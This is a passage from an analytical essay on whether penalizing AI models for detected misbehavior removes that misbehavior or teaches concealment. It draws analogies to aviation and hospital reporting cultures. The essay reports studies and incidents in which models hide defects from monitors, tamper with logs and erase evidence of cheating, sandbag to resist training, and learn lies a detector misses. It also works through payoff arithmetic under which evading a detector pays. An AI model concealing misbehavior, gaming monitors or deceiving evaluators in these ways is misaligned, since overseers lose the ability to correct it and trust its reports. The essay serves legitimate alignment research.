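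Confessions might then become more important, since Barak and colleagues report that they work even when a model writes no chain of thought. But they are not a full substitute for one. In many of the researchers' comparisons, a monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning. A model may also answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem the developer did not think to ask about.

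## Where the comparison between staff and trained models fails

Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* described OpenAI's 2025 penalty experiment for a general audience. The word "punishing" suggests a comparison with people such as the Dutch controllers, who reported fewer of their own incidents after a prosecutor charged three colleagues. But a penalty in training is a low score that changes the model, not a sanction that someone fears. The comparison fails in five ways, some of which are reasons to use penalties and others reasons to avoid them.

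### Concealment without foresight

The controllers whom the Dutch prosecutor did not charge worked out what a report might lead to. A training update can change a model's behavior without the model foreseeing anything. It strengthens whatever produced a high-scoring answer. If the answer scored well because a grader missed cheating, the update also strengthens the habits that helped the cheating go unnoticed. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares this with animal camouflage, which natural selection produces without any animal intending it.

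A promise of immunity can't prevent this kind of concealment, because there is no fear to relieve. A developer can also penalize one copy of a model without frightening or otherwise affecting the others, whereas Reason's aviation managers warned that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of reports.

However, some of the text that models learn from is about monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers taught GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to conceal product defects. They then trained it on documents about a monitor that reads its reasoning and a threat to shut it down if the monitor finds signs of concealment. Learning from such documents is closer to hearing about a colleague's punishment than to being punished. After this training, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the cases where a product had one, and the monitor caught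 only 39.5% of those denials. Further training reversed much of the effect, making the model disclose more defects and its remaining denials easier to catch.

Models can also expect a punishment that nobody has planned. In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorized message board. Adrianne LaNeave's essay about one part of the incident draws on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Some agents that had cheated on a test believed the evaluator would find out from their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to remove the evidence, although no such check existed.

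Agents like these resemble staff more closely than the mechanics of their training would suggest. LaNeave proposes telling some agents exactly what the evaluator can see and what happens if they disclose a mistake, and leaving the rules ambiguous for others. If both groups hid their mistakes equally often, concealment would look more like a default than a response to unclear rules.

### Changing incentives or changing aims

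An employer can change what staff gain or lose by breaking a rule, but this doesn't change their aims. In *Why “training against scheming” is hard* (2025), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagines a stock trader whose boss tells him to obey the law but pays him for profit. The trader learns to split illegal trades into pieces too small for the compliance system to detect. A better system might stop him, but he would still want the money.

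Training can change what a model tends to do. If a penalty removes the tendency to cheat, there is no cheating left to conceal. This is the best argument for penalizing models, and it has no good counterpart for hospital staff or air traffic controllers.

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* offers some evidence that correction can work this way. Researchers trained a small Google model to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to everyone else. This stood in for a model that misbehaves only when it is confident of not getting caught. They then trained it to give liberal answers to 16 users who were only subtly conservative, such as a wildlife officer who enjoyed shooting competitions. Afterward it gave liberal answers to openly conservative users about 85% of the time, up from almost never. With 800 examples instead of 16, it did so 99% of the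 time.

The researchers had distinguished three possible effects of such training: it could improve the model's aims, raise its estimate of the chance that any opportunity is a test, or teach it to tell tests from real opportunities. The results count against the third effect, because the correction spread to users unlike those in the training examples. But the model also began to describe many conservative users as liberal, so part of the change may have been in its estimate of users' politics. An employee who suspects that every unlocked cash drawer is a trap will leave the money alone only until he finds a drawer he is sure is not a trap.

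This test was also gentler than one that penalized the model. The researchers trained the model to imitate the right answers, so it had no chance to learn, through trial and error, a better way to hide the unwanted behavior. They had planted that behavior themselves, in a model far smaller than those in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* whose unwanted behavior persisted through training.

Penalties can also have narrow effects. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties during training as new bad patterns appear. In a counseling task, replies from a model trained without these penalties showed more than four of the unwanted patterns on average, compared with fewer than two under the new method. But a pattern kept growing until a penalty explicitly covered it. A human counselor criticized for one fault might also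 correct similar ones, but the model apparently did not.

### Honest errors and deliberate acts

The immunity that pilots get from ASRS excludes deliberate violations, and scheming is deliberate by definition. The aviation record therefore does not directly support sparing a scheming model from punishment. A just culture would allow managers to punish an employee who schemed.

The usual tests of culpability don't fit a model very well. In Reason's substitution test, an investigator considers whether a comparable colleague would have done the same thing. Another copy of the model probably would, because the same training produced both, so an investigator applying the test would blame the developer. The question of what the model deserves is therefore a poor guide to how to train it, though this is no reason to tolerate scheming.

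Barak and colleagues argue that deliberate misbehavior may also be easier for a model to confess than an honest mistake, because the model knows what it did. For the nurse who skipped the barcode scan, a deliberate act was harder to confess than an honest mistake. Their argument holds only if confessing doesn't threaten anything the model is trying to protect, which may not be true of a model that schemes to hide a long-term aim.

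Today's models rarely present such a clear case. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn said that current models don't really pursue coherent goals across different situations, so his team tests for covert actions as an easier substitute. A model that tricks a grader to finish a task may be closer to Marx's category of at-risk behavior than to sabotage.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 survey of the debate, is more favorable to training out cheating and sloppy work than to training out scheming. It says developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming. But the evidence of scheming may be less clear. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* considers a developer that catches a model doing something suspicious several times, but not often or seriously enough to justify shutting it down. Redwood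 thinks this developer would most likely want to keep training the model, and regards how well that would work as an open question.

### Records that are hard to understand

Employers depend on reports because they can't watch most of the work. A developer can record everything a model writes and does, as well as the internal states that produce each word. This weakens the case for leniency, because a developer that can find misbehavior without the model's reports loses less if the model stops making them.

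But someone still has to interpret the records. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents in the Hugging Face incident had done and why. The records may also be unreliable. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to deceive the test's scorer.

A confession can therefore be useful even when the developer has a complete recording, because it tells investigators where to look. It can also explain the purpose of an action that looks harmless by itself.

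### Promises and separate rewards

The FAA's promise of immunity could work only if American pilots trusted it, and in 1975 they didn't. A model doesn't need the same kind of trust, because OpenAI's method of rewarding a confession separately from the answer works whether or not the model believes the rewards are separate.

The separation is incomplete because both rewards change the same weights. Barak and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since a model writing a confession still has access to the internal states behind its answer, including anything it left out of its written reasoning. But rewarding deceptive answers could also make the confessions less honest. Sam Marks's group tried reserving a section for honest statements, and their attempt suggests that a model given a separate place to report won't necessarily behave differently there.

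Trust matters again if a model reasons about its evaluators, as the agents that hid their cheating did. The developer of such a model would have to make the protection believable as well as real.

### How a penalty can favor concealment

A penalty that applies only when a detector catches misbehavior also favors misbehavior that the detector misses. This lesson from the workplace applies to trained models despite these differences, because it depends on payoffs rather than fear.

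average score = gain − chance of detection × penalty − effort of concealment

Suppose misbehavior gains 1, clean work gains 0.6 and the penalty is 1. The detector catches open misbehavior 90% of the time, and concealment costs 0.1 in effort. The result depends on how often the detector catches concealed misbehavior:

| Conduct | No penalty | Detector catches 20% of concealed cases | Detector catches 40% of concealed cases |
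|---|---|---|---|
| Open misbehavior | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Concealed misbehavior | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Clean work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without a penalty, the model does best by misbehaving openly. The penalty makes open misbehavior the worst choice, but concealed misbehavior is better than clean work if the detector catches fewer than 30% of concealed cases. The detector's 90% success rate against open misbehavior doesn't affect whether concealment is better than clean work.

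A harsher penalty can compensate for a weak detector. If the detector catches 20% of concealed cases, clean work scores higher on average than concealment once the penalty exceeds 1.5. If the detector also wrongly flags 10% of clean work, the penalty must exceed 3, because it then lowers the average score for clean work too.

The developer could instead reduce the gain from misbehavior, for example by fixing a programming test that a model can pass without solving the problem. If that lowered the gain from 1 to 0.5, clean work would be the better option even without a penalty. This is equivalent to repairing the hospital's barcode scanner rather than disciplining the nurse.

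The 0.6 for clean work is only an average. On a task the model can't solve, an honest attempt might gain 0.2, so concealed misbehavior would gain more even if 40% of it were detected. A model could therefore learn to work honestly on easy tasks but cheat on hard ones and hide it.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a similar set of payoffs. The dataset contained about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. In one pair, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened to the company's app, and the AI either admits or denies that it recommended unsuitable content to children. A detector trained on a model's internal states flagged likely lies. A lie the detector missed was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers used these values to simulate people's preferences between replies, then trained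 models on those preferences.

If t is the share of lies the detector catches, a lie earns on average

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

If every lie were equally easy to catch, lying would be worthwhile only when the detection rate, t, was below one-third. But models trained with GRPO lied in the great majority of answers at detection rates below about 70%, because they had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. The detection rate on the original lies therefore overstated the chance of catching the new ones, just as the 90% rate for open misbehavior does in the example above.

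One trained model gave deceptive answers only 8% of the time when the detector caught 95% of the original lies, while another lied 93% of the time when the detector caught 57%. At least in this experiment, a penalty can deter lying if the detector is good enough, even though an undetected lie always earned a higher reward than the truth.

### Concealment the model never tries

Training can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt, six with open misbehavior and two with clean work. If each answer gets the average score for its type in the table, the group's mean is 0.225. Clean work scores 0.375 above that mean and open misbehavior 0.125 below it, so the update moves the model toward clean work.

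If a concealed answer that the detector catches 20% of the time replaces one of the openly misbehaving answers, the average reward becomes 0.3. Concealment then earns 0.4 more than the average and clean work earns 0.3 more, so both become more common at first. Once open misbehavior has disappeared and half the answers are clean and half concealed, clean work earns 0.05 less than the average and concealment 0.05 more. A developer watching the detector's flags during training might see a large improvement early on, before concealment began to replace honest work.

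Even rare attempts can start this process. If a model conceals misbehavior in one answer in 10,000, a training run of 800,000 answers will contain about 80 examples.

Cundy and Gleave's comparison of training methods supports this explanation. They also trained models with DPO, which uses existing pairs of answers instead of having the model try new ones. These models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. The training still reflected people's frequent preference for deceptive answers, but it gave the models much less opportunity to discover which lies escaped the detector.

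With GRPO, the researchers could also reduce lying by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting version. When the detector caught about 70% of the original lies, a strong enough penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty worked partly because the starting models were already fairly honest. It would help less if the starting model already schemed, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that it would be practical in the largest training runs.

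Hobbhahn therefore suggests training against scheming early, before a model has much practice at difficult tasks. If a model rarely tries to scheme, later training has less scheming to reinforce. But a capable model might also control which actions it tries. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning by deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. A model that withheld the actions its developer wanted could prevent training from reinforcing them.

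### Arguments for and against penalizing detected misbehavior

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* presents a case against penalties by default. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that a monitor can detect, and strong schemers that it can't. Suppose their probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. If penalties eliminate the weak schemers without favoring either of the other groups, the chance of an aligned model rises to 75%, but the chance of a strong schemer also rises, from 10% to 25%.

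To avoid increasing the chance of a strong schemer, training must improve the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers by a factor R, where

R ≥ 1 + P(weak schemer) ÷ P(aligned)

In the example, R must be at least 3, and according to the post there is little evidence that training would be that effective. Catching more scheming across different versions of a model makes the requirement stricter, although one might expect more examples to make the training safer.

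Whether penalties are a bad trade depends on what the developer would do with a weak schemer. If it would refuse to deploy the model, penalties replace a failure it can catch with one it can't. If it has to deploy something, reducing the chance of any schemer from 70% to 25% might be worth the added risk. The post allows for this exception and acknowledges that R is largely a matter of judgment, so the formula identifies what people disagree about but doesn't settle it.

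One commenter on the post would keep monitors as far from training as possible, because a developer that trains against a monitor can no longer rely on it to measure misbehavior. Another thought training against a monitor was reasonable for frequent, minor failures, such as deliberately poor work, because seeing the same failures repeatedly has little value.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, defends research into training models with detectors that read their internal states in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all alignment training rewards an imperfect measure of good behavior. Detectors might help developers specify things they can't judge from behavior, such as whether a model acted well for the right reason. Nanda doesn't know whether training the most advanced models this way would be beneficial overall,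 but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

Bronson Schoen replied that the essential safeguard is a detector the developer keeps out of training. He worries that companies will assume a useful method is safe unless someone proves it causes concealment. Nanda answered that detectors don't all fail together, so one may still catch a model that evades another. They agree that evidence should decide the matter, but Schoen wants it before a company adopts the method.

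The 2026 survey favors using at least some detectors in training, especially several different ones together. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert hidden flaws into code. When training used only a monitor of the final code, the model used its reasoning to make the flaws more sophisticated. When training used only a monitor of the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to argue that the flaws were harmless. When training used both, the model could not use its reasoning to hide flaws better without alerting the reasoning monitor. This suggests that hiding from several detectors can be too difficult for a model to learn, though a more capable model might manage it.

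The survey also includes Josh Levy's criticism of the OpenAI experiment that many opponents of penalties cite. The monitor used for the penalties could see the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could avoid the penalty by changing its written reasoning while continuing to cheat. A monitor that saw both might have made honest work the easier option. OpenAI restricted the monitor deliberately to isolate the effect on reasoning, so the result is sound but doesn't show what every penalty will do.

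Matt MacDermott proposes using a detector to reject models instead of penalizing them. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce aligned models. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones, but training can easily teach a model to pass. If the developer adds the test to training, the chance of an aligned model stays at about 10%. If it discards each model that fails and tries another training method, half of those that pass will be aligned:

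(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.5

Discarding a model that fails the test preserves the detector's value, but it is expensive when the model is large. A developer that keeps training models with similar methods until one passes may also select for models that can fool the test, though more slowly than if it trained on the test directly.

### An experiment to separate removal from concealment

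To find out whether a penalty has removed misbehavior or hidden it, researchers need to count misbehavior without relying on the detector the penalty is based on. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports one set of experiments in which a monitor's score stayed at its minimum while the models still cheated in every training run.

A suitable experiment could use programming tasks with a hidden check that reveals every case of cheating but never affects the reward. Researchers would take three identical copies of a model that sometimes cheats, penalize one whenever a detector caught it cheating, penalize another equally often but at random, and leave the third unpenalized. The random penalties would show how much of any change came from penalties in general rather than from their link to detected cheating. Some tasks should look like tests, while others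 should give the model good reason to think nobody is checking.

| Effect of the penalty | Actual cheating | Share the training detector catches |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Falls in both kinds of task | Stays about the same |
| Concealment | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Better recognition of tests | Falls only in apparent tests | Stays about the same |

These effects can occur together, so the researchers would have to report both quantities. They should also use a second detector, not used in training, to find out whether the model had learned to evade one detector or had become harder to monitor in general. Repeating the experiment with copies that had already seen a few examples of concealment would test whether the other copies stayed honest only because they had never tried concealing anything.

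A model's own account of its behavior can't replace the hidden check. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models that each have one of 14 known hidden behaviors and were trained not to admit it. This training made them confess less often, so a lower confession rate can't show that a behavior is gone. Such models are useful because researchers know which behavior to look for, but a behavior planted on purpose may be easier or harder to remove than one that developed in ordinary training.

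Redwood proposes a related experiment to measure how many examples of cheating a developer must catch to train it away. A very large number would be discouraging for efforts to train away scheming, because a developer might catch only a handful of cases. Hobbhahn would also save one set of very different tests for a single use at the end, so that researchers can't gradually adjust their training to it.

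Even this experiment could miss a model that behaves well because it thinks it is still in training. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* suggests that reinforcement learning may strengthen that belief so much that it persists after training. Such a model might behave well throughout its use, so the hidden check would record no cheating. The developer would find out that the model's aims hadn't changed only if something convinced the model that training was over.
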